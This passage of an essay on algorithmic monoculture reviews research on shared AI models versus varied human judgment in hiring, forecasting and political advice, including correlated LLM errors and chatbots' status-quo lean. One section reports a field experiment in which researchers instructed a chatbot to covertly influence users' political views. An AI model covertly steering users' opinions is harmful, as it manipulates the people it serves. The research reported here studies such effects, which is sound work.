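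An ensemble can remove the trade-off in the table. If a shared algorithm gave each applicant the highest of the 25 firms' estimates, the firms would hire the same people as they would with separate algorithms, and everyone hired would get their first choice. In the simulations of repeated hiring, an ensemble that pooled the firms' starting information lost much less value over time than separate algorithms did, and it produced about as much information on which candidates were best.

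But Hedden and Raghavan doubt that anyone would build it. One firm's algorithm might use a personality test and another's might use social media posts, and collecting both for every applicant may cost more than it is worth. Reproducing the variety of human judgment would mean asking hiring managers across all the firms for their opinions, which could defeat the purpose of having an algorithm. Competition might lead firms to look for good candidates whom the shared algorithm overlooks, since they can profit by finding them. But to the extent that firms do this, the market stops being a monoculture.

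### Correcting one algorithm instead of many people

Hedden and Raghavan suggest that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when there is only one algorithm. An investigator can trace every hiring outcome under monoculture to one ranking, whereas outcomes under polyculture depend on many rankings and on the order in which firms hire.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that an algorithm is easier to examine than a person. Hiring managers may hide their reasons or not know them, and they can't reliably say what they would have decided if an applicant had been of another race. An auditor can change the applicant's race in the data and run the algorithm again. The auditor can also inspect the choices its designers made: which outcome to predict, which facts about applicants to consider, and how to train the algorithm, including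 which past cases it learns from. The paper shows that any discrimination by the algorithm can be divided among these choices, so an investigator knows where to look for the cause.

Mullainathan (2019), in *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, compares two studies that he co-wrote. In the first, the researchers spent months faxing fictitious résumés to employers and found that those with white-sounding names received 50 percent more callbacks. They couldn't tell which firms were at fault and had no simple way to change the minds of thousands of managers. The second study examined a program that helped decide which patients got extra medical care. The program measured sickness by past spending, so it underestimated the needs of Black patients, on whom society spends less. Removing this bias would have more than doubled the number of Black patients receiving extra help.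 The researchers found the bias by statistical analysis, and both they and the manufacturer built prototypes of a fix.

The medical program could be corrected easily, but it had affected roughly a hundred million people in the United States, which shows how far one design mistake can spread. Correction is also easy only under certain conditions. Mullainathan calls for stored training data and a well-funded regulator with trained auditors, and wrote in 2019 that proper regulation did not exist. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that, without safeguards, algorithms could make discrimination even harder to detect. Axios' *A tug-of-war over biased AI* (2019) describes a camp that rejected repair as the goal and wanted AI kept out of some high-stakes decisions.

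Measurement also gives programs less of an advantage over people than it may seem. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the same method to estimate unjustified disparities in both kinds of decision. A program's clearer advantages are that an auditor can rerun it with one fact changed and that its developer can update every copy.

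These advantages carry over only partly to language models. Anyone can ask a model the same question thousands of times and change one detail. But Kleinberg and colleagues wrote about screening programs that predict a definite outcome from fixed, stored data, and they explicitly excluded fast-changing systems such as Google search. Advice about a bypass road can't be checked against a later outcome, as a loan prediction can be checked against defaults. Any mistake in correcting a lean also reaches every user. Tests of the models themselves would have to show whether developers do find and correct such leans.

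### Advice has no fixed number of places

A fixed number of jobs limits how many people lose out, but it doesn't correct a bias in who loses out. Opinions don't have even that limit, because when a model moves one resident's support for the bypass from 50 to 51, nobody else has to move to 49. An election may have a fixed number of seats, but that doesn't push the votes back towards neutral.

Hedden and Raghavan limit their main conclusions to settings that resemble hiring, and leave medicine and criminal justice to later work. They use film awards as an example of a setting without fixed, exclusive places. Every jury can choose the same best actor, so a shared ranking would probably exclude more actors than separate rankings would. They expect competition to reduce this effect, since viewers would lose interest in later ceremonies that only repeated the first. Drug companies also have a reason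 not to pursue the same compound, and people who publish AI-written content want to stand out from their competitors, but a resident asking about the bypass has no such reason to want a different answer from the neighbours'.

Peng and Garg contrast hiring with a market in which each model provider can serve unlimited users. They cite work by Jagadeesan and colleagues showing that users in such a market can become worse off as models improve, because the models' predictions grow more alike and a user is less likely to find a provider that gets their case right.

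The exploration objection is also stronger for advice than for hiring. The theorem about the two options assumes that any number of people can choose the same one, and Hedden and Raghavan say that where this holds, there is a strong reason to prefer polyculture. If millions of people ask which of two exercises to try for back pain and all get the same answer, very few will try the other and find out whether it works better.

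An advice service can put one question to AI models from several companies and combine their answers at little cost, whereas consulting every hiring manager in an industry is expensive. Combining the answers would cancel only the leans that differ between the companies' models.

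## The case that a small lean barely moves society

The one-point shift in the bypass example depends on the assumption that every resident consulted the model and absorbed its entire lean. Several researchers in political science and communication think AI's real effect on public opinion is far smaller than people fear. They mostly write about deliberate persuasion and false stories rather than unintended leans, but many of their reasons apply to political information of any kind.

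### Why campaigns change so few minds

In *Misinformation reloaded*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) respond to fears that generative AI, which produces text, images or sound, will make misinformation more plentiful, more convincing and better tailored to each reader. They argue that false stories are already free and abundant online, yet the average user sees very few of them. A small, very active group accounts for most of the consumption because its members seek these stories out, and a larger supply does not make more people want them.

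Better fakes would also go largely unseen, since most people get their news from the same few mainstream outlets. Reliable content is so much more common that AI would have to raise the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news to tip the balance, according to an earlier estimate the three cite. AI makes tailored messages cheaper to write, but the main expense is getting them in front of people.

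Simon and Altay extended the argument after the 2024 elections in *Don't Panic Yet* (2025). Much of their evidence comes from political campaigns, which try harder than almost anyone to persuade large numbers of people. Spending in the 2024 US election cycle exceeded $15 billion. Yet Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising and found an average effect of zero on Americans' choices in general elections. Nine new experiments of their own gave the same average. Another team showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 online ads each over eight months, with minimal impact.

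Simon and Altay give several reasons to expect a small lean to have little effect on society. Many voters acquire a party loyalty early in life and judge later information by it. New information usually changes people's beliefs only slightly, and the change rarely lasts. People discount sources they distrust, and they regularly encounter opposing views from other people and media. Even a close relationship with an AI companion might not change someone's politics much, since there is little evidence that people adopt the politics of their romantic partners.

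Later work by sceptics reaches similar conclusions. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will keep consuming relatively little political news even if AI use becomes widespread. In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon accepts that AI can persuade but doubts it will significantly affect election results in the near future. He worries more about a slow loss of trust in institutions.

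This evidence is strongest for general elections, where voters can learn much of what they want to know from a candidate's party label. Few people have lifelong loyalties on local questions such as whether to build a bypass, and Simon and Altay accept that AI content could have more influence where few other messages circulate. An average of zero also doesn't exclude small effects. The experiment with 754 ads per voter found small effects on turnout, which the researchers could distinguish from zero only because the study was so large. Simon and Altay conclude that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects of AI on elections but not subtler ones.

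Distrust also offers only partial protection. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT tried to correct an economic misconception held by about 2,100 Americans. Beforehand, some of them read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources close to the party they opposed, and saw a photograph of OpenAI's Sam Altman with a politician from that party. Even this explicit and rather heavy-handed warning made the conversations only 28 percent less effective at changing views than they were for people who got no warning. Most people in the unwarned group had no strong opinion about ChatGPT's politics, and a small lean would give them little reason to form one.

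### From a changed answer to a changed vote

Persuasion experiments usually measure what people tell a researcher straight after a conversation. Heise's *AI chatbots can change political preferences more than election advertising* reports that chatbots shifted preferences by as much as 10 percentage points before elections in several countries. In the same article, Simon pointed out that a changed preference does not automatically become a different vote, and Christian Hoffmann, a political communication researcher, doubted that the participants had really changed their minds.

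*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) partly supports this caution. The researchers found no correlation between AI's effects on attitudes and its effects on behaviour, so a survey answer may be a poor guide to what someone will do, and can understate AI's influence as well as overstate it. The AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points, and a study of attitudes alone can miss people who already agreed with a cause and only needed a push to act. However, the participants were paid to talk to the AI, and signing a petition takes less effort than voting.

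### What it costs to persuade one voter

The most explicit version of the argument about exposure comes from Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They take from the political scientist John Zaller the idea that persuasion has two steps: a person must first receive a message and then accept it. Most experiments measure only the second step, because they pay people to pay attention. A campaign has to pay for both, so the quantity that matters to it is

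cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person / share of those reached who are persuaded

In survey experiments by Chen and colleagues, a conversation with a chatbot was about as persuasive as a campaign video. On one immigration question, both still had an effect of about 5 percentage points roughly a month later, and the researchers use that figure as their starting point for both methods.

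To adjust the video's survey result for real life, Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of the effect would remain if people saw the video as a YouTube ad they couldn't skip. The median answer was 14 percent, but the researchers used the lowest, 1 percent, which leaves an effect of 0.05 percentage points, or one person in 2,000. Political practitioners put the price of such ads at about $50 per thousand views, so the 2,000 views needed to persuade one voter cost about $100.

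To get people to talk to the chatbot, they advertised on Meta's platforms, once with no reward and once with a $1 payment. They also priced recruitment through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies.

| Method | Cost of reaching one person | Share persuaded | Cost per persuaded voter | Estimated votes at scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube ad | $0.05 | 0.05% | $100 | 21,000 from 42 million viewers |
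| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | 5% | $48 | 5,500 from 110,000 members |
| Chatbot, Meta ad with payment | $2.64 | 5% | $53 | 57,000 from 130 million who see the ad |
| Chatbot, Meta ad without payment | $3.68 | 5% | $74 | no estimate |

Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy*, reports that the version in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* gives a range of $48 to $75 for chatbots. Both versions conclude that traditional methods are currently easier to scale. Prolific has too few members to swing a national vote, and fewer than one in a hundred people who saw the Meta ad offering payment sent the chatbot at least two messages.

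Chatbots' lower price depends on an assumption by Chen and colleagues that ads keep 1 percent of their effect outside the survey while chatbots keep all of it, an imbalance they acknowledge. If ads kept 14 percent, the median expert's figure, they would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. Ads are cheaper than chatbots as long as they keep more than about 2 percent. If chatbots also kept only 14 percent, they would cost between $340 and $530 per persuaded voter. The figures therefore don't show that chatbots are a bargain for campaigns, which if anything supports the sceptics' case.

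The conclusion about scale is also less secure, because the table shows more votes from Meta than from YouTube. Chen and colleagues say the Meta figure may be an upper limit, since people may respond more readily to an ad from a university. But with the median expert's 14 percent, the same YouTube campaign would yield nearly 300,000 votes. A "vote" in these estimates is a changed answer to a survey question about college tuition for illegal immigrants, so the doubts about converting answers into votes apply to every row.

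Newer models have changed persuasion more than exposure. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that models released in 2025 persuaded people more than campaign ads did, but this study also paid people to take part. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) acknowledges that being persuasive does not bring an audience. Across digital content, the number of people who see a message varies far more than its effect on each of them, so exposure can matter more than persuasiveness.

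### An assistant that people already consult

All the recruitment costs in the table are for getting people's attention. A campaign has to pay to start each conversation, but someone who asks an assistant about a ballot question starts one unprompted. If the assistant's ordinary answers lean, the lean reaches that person at no extra cost. The first term in the framework then falls to zero, which removes the main obstacle that Chen and colleagues identify.

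Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that ChatGPT and five of its rivals together already had 121 million daily users in March 2025, almost three times the audience of the month-long YouTube campaign. If 42 million people asked one model about the same ballot question, its lean would have to sway only one in 2,000 of them to match the campaign's 21,000 votes. Chen, Kalla and Le warn that people increasingly treat AI systems as authoritative sources on politics, and that anyone who gained control of such a system could exploit this.

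Demand limits the reach of misinformation, but that limit also doesn't apply to a lean in ordinary answers. Residents can get a slanted account of the bypass just by asking for an account of it. Simon, Altay and Mercier deliberately set aside the mistakes chatbots make when well-meaning people use them, because they saw no clear way for such mistakes to spread and put society at risk. But a shared lean doesn't need to spread between users, because each of them gets it directly from the model.

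Simon and Altay compare a chatbot's wrong answer to the inaccurate things people hear from friends, relatives and colleagues, which rarely change anyone's politics much. The comparison is fair for one listener, but across a whole population the friends' errors may partly cancel out in a way that the model's do not.

Even when reaching people costs nothing, they still have to ask about politics. In surveys that Simon and Altay cite, only 7 percent of people used generative AI for news in 2025, and 27 percent trusted it for news and information about politics in 2024. These figures are early, and Simon and Altay expected use to grow. The figures also leave out people who ask about a policy without thinking of it as news, but they show that an AI model can have many users and far fewer who ask it about politics.

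The closest test of a hidden lean in everyday use also supports the sceptics. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment in which researchers instructed an AI chatbot to influence its users covertly. The chatbot changed their views only slightly, even though the design probably gave it more opportunities to do so than ordinary use would. The researchers kept its instructions mild to avoid suspicion, so a determined company might achieve more. They could still distinguish the effect from zero, and they note that effects of this size could matter in a close election.

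### Switching to another model

Sceptics can also argue that users are free to switch. Several companies offer similar assistants, so a person who dislikes the slant of one can open another within minutes, and a company whose model leaned noticeably would risk losing customers. Simon and Altay accept that a company might deliberately tilt its own system for political reasons, but they expect people to notice "all but the subtlest attempts", the public to object and regulators to intervene.

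Some evidence suggests that suspicion drives users away. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, people who got the strongest warning were less willing to let an AI challenge their political and economic opinions again. Left-wing organisers in the United States have also started a "QuitGPT" campaign over political donations from AI companies and their executives.

In both cases, though, people were reacting to something they knew about. The researchers had told participants that ChatGPT was biased, and the donations were in the news. If a model leaves a resident at 51 instead of 50, the resident sees nothing to complain about and has no reason to switch. Switching also helps only if the new model leans differently. Competition is therefore more likely to limit how far a model leans than to remove a lean of a point or so, unless someone measures that lean and publishes the result.

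## Whether human biases really cancel

The case against a shared model depends on human biases differing enough to cancel out when added together. Fictitious job applications, like those in the résumé study Mullainathan described, are a good way to test this because researchers can assign the names at random.

### One lean that cancels and one that doesn't

For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 such applications to 108 of the largest US companies. They chose up to 125 entry-level jobs at each company, each in a different county, and sent each job four pairs of applications. One application in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. Employers contacted 24 percent of the applicants within 30 days, but the rate was 2.1 percentage points lower for Black names than for white ones.

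The racial gap varied widely between firms, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points after allowing for chance. But the firms seem to have differed in the size of their bias rather than its direction. The results are consistent with none of the 108 firms favouring Black names.

On average, employers contacted men and women about equally often, but some firms preferred men and others preferred women, so the gap had a standard deviation of 2.7 points between firms. Applicants whose graduation dates implied they were over 40 faced an average penalty of 0.6 points, with a standard deviation of 1.1.

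The first two columns of figures below come from Kline and colleagues. The last two are square roots of the expected squared lean of an average, calculated with the earlier formula and assuming that firms' departures from the average are unrelated to each other. All figures are in percentage points.

| Trait | Average gap | Standard deviation between firms | Typical gap at one firm | Typical gap averaged over 108 firms |
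|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black or white name | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Over or under 40 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Male or female | about 0 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0.3 |

Averaging across firms removes most of the gender gap because some firms favor men and others favor women. Averaging also evens out differences in how firms treat Black applicants, but a gap of 2.1 points remains, and adding more firms of the same kind would not reduce it.

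This can happen even when employers don't influence one another. Bommasani and colleagues found that the pattern of rejections in these data is what one would expect if employers decided independently. Each employer can decide independently and still be slightly less likely to call back a Black applicant.

Applicants also rarely choose from the whole economy. Industry explains roughly half of the variation between firms in both the racial and the gender gap, so two firms in the same industry have a correlation of about 0.5. At that correlation, the biases of any number of firms in one industry cancel no more than those of two independent firms would. The 0.3 in the table is therefore somewhat too low. Clothing shops, for example, tended to favour women, so a man who applies only to clothing shops will face a similar lean at each one.

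Kline and colleagues doubt that screening software caused the differences between firms, because the gaps varied little between the outside systems that run the firms' hiring websites. They also found much smaller racial gaps at firms that each used the same central phone numbers to call applicants back. This is only a correlation, but it gives some reason to doubt that spreading decisions among more people always reduces bias.

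### Harm without a direction

The gender gap nearly disappears across all firms combined, but discrimination still harms individual applicants. If the firms' gaps follow a bell curve around zero, the average firm favours one sex by about 2.2 points, slightly more than the average racial gap. If a wholesaler passes over a woman, a clothing shop's preference for women helps her only if she also applies there. Kline and colleagues estimate that the most biased fifth of firms account for nearly 60 percent of the contacts that men and women lose to gender discrimination.

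Differences between professionals' judgments can do severe harm, as with the asylum judges mentioned earlier. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein recommend that organisations check for such differences with a noise audit, in which several professionals judge the same cases separately and an analyst measures how much their answers differ.

A noise audit is useful because it doesn't require anyone to know the right answer, but for the same reason it can't detect a lean that all the professionals share. If every judge in a courthouse added a year to every sentence, an audit could find perfect agreement. Kline and colleagues could measure the shared lean as well as the scatter because they had the contact rate for similar applications with white names as a reference.

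### How independent are forecasters?

Forecasts can also eventually be checked against the outcome. Spiro gives error correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. At 0.1, even a very large crowd would be only as accurate as about ten independent people, and at 0.3, about three.

Spiro takes the range from a 2014 paper by Mannes, Soll and Larrick on choosing a small group of good judges from a crowd. Other evidence, including an earlier manuscript by the same researchers, suggests higher correlations. That manuscript, *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012), analysed 31,700 estimates of quantities such as temperatures, distances and prices by nearly 1,400 participants in laboratory studies, along with about 28,000 forecasts by professional economists. The error of the crowd's average answer was lower than the average error of its members by 37 percent in the laboratory data and by 21 percent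 for the economists.

If errors follow a bell curve and have a correlation between 0.1 and 0.3, averaging a large crowd should reduce the error by roughly 45 to 70 percent. The smaller reductions that Mannes and colleagues found correspond to correlations of about 0.4 for the laboratory participants and 0.6 for the economists. At those correlations, the crowds are about as accurate as averages of 2.5 and 1.6 independent people, respectively. These conversions are rough, but they are far from Spiro's range.

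The economists' forecasts came from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. The 2014 paper also used a Philadelphia Fed survey, according to *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, an article from Duke Fuqua, Soll and Larrick's business school. In *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025) estimated the correlations between economists' errors directly from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, using forecasts from 1968 to 2023. The correlations were 0.80 to 0.84 for economic growth and 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation, depending on how far ahead the economists were forecasting.

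At those correlations, the survey's panel of about 40 economists is equivalent to only 1.2 independent forecasters on growth and 1.5 to 1.7 on inflation. Averaging five economists' forecasts of next-quarter growth, instead of relying on one, reduces the squared error by 16 percent. Adding ten more forecasters reduces it by less than a further 3 percent of the original error.

The formula treats every pair of forecasters as equally correlated, but real forecasters aren't. Diebold and colleagues prove that the formula still holds exactly for the average over all possible groups of a given size if ρ is replaced by the average covariance between forecasters divided by their average variance. Unlike an ordinary correlation, their calculation doesn't subtract each forecaster's average error, so it includes any constant bias that the forecasters share.

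Economists elsewhere seem similar. *A Comparison of Small Crowd Selection Methods* (Olsson and Loveday, 2015) made 30 comparisons using forecasts of growth, inflation and unemployment in the United States and the euro zone. On average, the whole crowd's squared error was 79 percent of the typical individual's, which again suggests a correlation of nearly 0.8 between forecasters' errors.

### Shared surprises

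Some of this correlation comes from unpredictable events rather than shared bias. When a pandemic shuts down an economy, every growth forecast made beforehand turns out too high, even the sensible ones. Two ideal forecasters who both give an event a 70 percent chance will both be off by 30 points if it happens and 70 points if it doesn't, so their errors are identical even though neither is biased. The economists' correlations therefore overstate how much bias they share. This problem affects the laboratory figure of 0.4 less, because distances and prices don't depend on future events.

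The same problem affects comparisons between people and AI. Spiro reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between three companies' models, which he describes as three to five times the human range. But the models were predicting yes-or-no events, where shared surprises count heavily, and the human range comes from other tasks. The economists' errors on growth are at least as strongly correlated as the models' errors on those events. Researchers would have to give people and models the same questions to find out which group is more varied.

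Some shared errors come from the way people think. Steyvers and Miller (2014) give examples of distortions that ordinary averaging can't remove, including overconfidence, ignoring how common an event is, and expecting what one hopes for.

People may also have passed these errors on to the models. Spiro compared human and model errors across five topics, including technology and economics. The average human errors from before ChatGPT's release had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' errors. Spiro suspects that the models inherited human biases from their training data. Five topics are too few to establish this. If it is right, part of the lean in a model's answers is human bias that didn't cancel out across people.

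### Leans that people shared before AI

Experts also share biases. Olsson and Loveday cite positive correlations between people predicting sports results, sales managers making forecasts, and doctors estimating whether patients in intensive care would survive. These correlations are usually explained by experts' similar data, education and training. Until the 1960s, doctors routinely removed children's tonsils, often unnecessarily and sometimes with bad consequences. They had little information of their own and copied other doctors, so a parent who asked for a second opinion could easily get the same bad advice again. A textbook or written guideline can spread a mistake in much the same way, because everyone who follows it gets the same text.

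News channels do this with political opinions. Fox News, a conservative American cable channel, began broadcasting in October 1996. Each local cable company decided whether and when to carry it, so neighbouring towns often got it in different years. *The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) used these differences as a natural experiment, comparing how the Republican share of the presidential vote changed between 1996 and 2000 in 9,256 towns. About a fifth of the towns had the channel by the 2000 election.

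Republicans gained 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns with Fox News than in towns without it, after adjustments for geography and the local cable service. DellaVigna and Kaplan found no such difference between the two groups of towns from 1988 to 1992 or from 1992 to 1996, before the channel could have affected the vote, which suggests that the channel didn't simply reach towns that were already turning conservative. But the result depended on the data and methods, since an earlier draft of the paper had found no effect.

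Only about 35 percent of American households could get the channel in 2000, so the national effect was smaller, at 0.15 to 0.2 points. That is about 200,000 votes, which DellaVigna and Kaplan think was probably enough to decide that year's close presidential election. They estimate that the channel persuaded 3 to 8 percent of its non-Republican viewers to vote Republican, counting anyone who had watched it in the past week as a viewer. A stricter definition of a viewer raises the estimate to 11 to 28 percent. A follow-up chapter, *The Political Impact of Media Bias*, gives a baseline estimate of 4 to 8 percent.

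Martin and Yurukoglu later studied how much slanted cable news changes votes. They relied on differences in Fox News's channel number from place to place, which affect how many people come across it. Their estimates suggest that by 2008 the channel may have raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by about 6 points, far more than in 2000.

Voters who never watched Fox News could still pick up its lean from people who did. In the bypass example, a resident might ask ten friends and count them as ten separate advisers, though all ten follow the same news. Republicans also gained about 0.7 points in Senate elections, most of which the channel did not cover directly, so its viewers seem to have become more conservative in general.

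These results also limit how far one can generalise from the campaign experiments that found no average effect on voters' choices. Viewers chose to watch Fox News and could watch it every day, much as people choose to consult an AI assistant. But Fox's effect was smaller in towns with more cable channels, which suggests that competing sources offset some of it. Viewers could also notice the channel's politics much more easily than users can notice a one-point lean.

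### Comparing people with a model

Human biases cancel out in the total when they point in different directions, as the employers' preferences between men and women did. They cancel much less when people learned them from the same culture, profession or news source. The comparison between a model and human advisers can therefore differ from one bias to another, even within the same set of decisions.

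Suppose all 108 firms let one model choose whom to contact, and it leaned 1 point against Black applicants and 1 point against women. The racial gap would fall from 2.1 points to 1, while the overall gender gap would rise from close to zero to 1 point. But the gender gap at a typical firm would shrink from 2.7 points to 1, so many applicants would be treated more fairly even though women as a group would get fewer contacts.

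To work this out for a real model, someone would have to measure the average human lean and its spread, using the same cases and reference as for the model. They would have to give more weight to the employers, columnists and channels that affect more people.

Advisers can also agree for reasons other than bias. Ten employers who reject the same applicant may share a prejudice, or they may all have noticed that the applicant lacks a necessary skill. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, separate these possibilities for language models. They change the name or graduation date on an otherwise identical job profile and record how much each model's choice shifts. If two models' choices shift in the same way, the models share a bias. To measure other agreement, such as about skills, the researchers average each model's choices over all versions of a profile and compare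 the averages. Giving the same profiles to human recruiters would show how much of their agreement comes from bias and allow a direct comparison with the models.

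## Whether models from different companies lean the same way

The residents of the second town could split their questions about the bypass among assistants from several companies. The leans that differ between those assistants would partly cancel, so how much competition helps depends on how alike the companies' models are.

### The same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models using data from two leaderboards, which are public rankings of models by test score. The leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, provided 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. Stanford University's Helm leaderboard provided 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions. Two good models often agree because both are right, so the researchers counted how often a pair of models chose the same wrong option on questions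 both got wrong.

Each Helm question has three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. The average pair agreed 60 percent of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, which lowers the chance rate to 12.7 percent, but the average pair still agreed 42.3 percent of the time. Nearly every pair on both leaderboards agreed more often than chance would predict. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 percent of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

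When two models both got a question wrong, sharing a developer raised their chance of giving the same wrong answer by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. On Helm, accuracy mattered more than sharing a developer. In the researchers' regression, two models of average accuracy from different companies agree on 60 percent of their shared errors, rising to about 74 percent when each model is one standard deviation more accurate. So people who switch between the best models of rival companies may get less variety than the number of companies suggests.

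The similarity also makes it less useful to have one model check another. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark the others' answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted mistakes it would also have made.

### Twenty firms with different models

In a test closer to everyday use, Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and rated a quarter of the 1,800 combinations by hand. They defined a model's error as its rating minus the human one. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, these errors had a correlation of about 0.65, which makes even a large group of such models equivalent to only about one and a half independent ones. The true correlation may be lower, because the models' errors are measured against the same human ratings, and any quirk in those ratings makes the models look more alike.

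The researchers then simulated a labour market in which each firm interviews the quarter of applicants it ranks highest. If firms ranked applicants at random, the share who got no interviews from n firms would be 0.75ⁿ, which is 0.3 percent for twenty firms. When twenty firms used different language models, about 20 percent of applicants got no interviews, which is about what five or six firms would produce if they ranked at random.

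Using different models still helped a great deal. If all twenty firms had used one model for the same job description, 75 percent of applicants would have had no interview. Random choice is also an odd standard for judging recruiters, since some of the 20 percent may have been unsuited to the job.

The results changed again when each firm had one job to fill and 60 applicants competed for 30 jobs. As Peng and Garg's theory predicts, the people hired got jobs they liked more when all firms shared a model. Sharing also reduced the advantage of applying widely. Someone who sent 30 applications was about twice as likely to be hired as someone who sent one, compared with seven times as likely when firms ranked at random. Among the arrangements that used language models, firms made the best hires with the latest model from each company. These models were more alike than a random selection of models,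 but their accuracy outweighed that drawback.

### Newer models

The "latest" models in that simulation date from 2024. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, on 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

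This figure may not be comparable with the 60 percent on Helm. It seems to be the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, which tends to be higher than agreement between pairs. If three models answer A, A and B, two thirds of them chose the most popular option, but only one of the three possible pairs agrees. Some questions were also faulty, and models can fail together on such questions without sharing any bias. A few depended on a document that the models didn't have, and one offered the option "thirty percent (10%)".

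A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the average model was right on 74.6 percent. Manrique and colleagues conclude that polling several models doesn't help, because Gemini alone was right on 90.5 percent. But the vote beat 11 of the 15 models, so someone who doesn't know which model is best would still gain from asking them all. The gain could have been much larger, since at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions.

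The models also grouped by ability more than by company. Claude Opus answered more like Gemini than like Claude Sonnet, which Anthropic also makes. Manrique and colleagues take this as a sign that models resemble each other because they have reached a similar level of competence, rather than because they share an origin.

### How much agreement to expect

Differences in question difficulty could account for some of this agreement, as they could for the joint failures that Toups and colleagues found in commercial systems. Suppose two unrelated models each get 90 percent of the easy questions right and 30 percent of the hard ones, on a test with equal numbers of both. Each scores 60 percent overall. From those scores alone, we would expect both to be right on 36 percent of questions and both wrong on 16 percent, so they would match on 52 percent. But they match on 82 percent of the easy questions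 and 58 percent of the hard ones, or 70 percent overall, and the extra 18 points come entirely from the difference in difficulty.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed both leaderboards in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. They estimated an ability for each model and a difficulty for each answer option. Once they accounted for both, most of the correlation between models disappeared, and for some pairs it turned slightly negative. (Garg also worked on the 2025 study, and Raghavan on the theorem about the two firms.)

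But their second experiment is a reason to distrust that result. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, which presumably share much of their design and training data, the correlation almost vanished. A question that every OpenAI model gets wrong looks hard if there are no other models to compare. As Jo and colleagues added models from other companies, the correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared. If all the models on a leaderboard share a blind spot, the same method will count it as difficulty, so monoculture gets harder to measure as more of the models share the same blind spots.

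Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement, so the choice of baseline has to depend on the purpose. Testing whether the companies' training has made their models alike requires removing the effect of question difficulty. That effect should probably stay in when the aim is to estimate what happens to a million users, because if a hard question leads every model to the same wrong answer, all their users get that answer.

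### A preference for existing policy

In a paper in *Environmental Research Communications*, Seth Wynes and two colleagues at the University of Waterloo looked for a chatbot bias that could push society in a particular direction, which matching wrong answers on a law exam would not do. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes their method. In one prompt, a political staffer asks whether to make wind turbines pause during bird migration, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1 percent. The chatbot advises against it. In another, the pause is already policy and the staffer is considering repealing it. The same chatbot advises keeping it.

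The researchers wrote 24 such scenarios and varied the size of the trade-off from 1 to 100 percent, each time describing the plan once as new and once as existing. They put the resulting 4,800 prompts to six chatbots. On average, the chatbots backed the plan about 70 percent of the time when it already existed and about 34 percent when it was new. An adviser who judged only the trade-off would have given the same answer in both cases, so the 36-point gap measures a lean without anyone having to decide which policies are good.

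Only 6.2 percent of the variation in answers depended on which chatbot was answering, and two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern. The 70 and 34 percent figures are averages over the six chatbots, so a population that divided its questions equally among them would still get the whole gap between those figures. The chance of a recommendation to go ahead doubled. DeWeerdt (2026) reports in *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action* that the models were 7.5 times more likely to advise staying the course, but 7.5 is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities.

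According to ScholarPeer, the researchers found no strong sign of the lean in advice on recipes or home heating. For cars, the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) reports that chatbots recommended electric vehicles more often to users in Norway than in Canada, but in both countries less often than people were already buying them. The policy result also comes from only 24 scenarios, which the researchers repeated with different percentages.

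People also prefer the status quo, so a chatbot that does the same isn't necessarily worse than a human adviser. But PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a comparison in which language models endorsed inaction in moral dilemmas more often than people did. The models also tended to answer "no", even when a question was reworded so that the same advice required a "yes". This could explain part of the Waterloo result. In the wind turbine example, a chatbot that answered "no" to both the pause and its repeal would seem to favour whichever policy was already in place.

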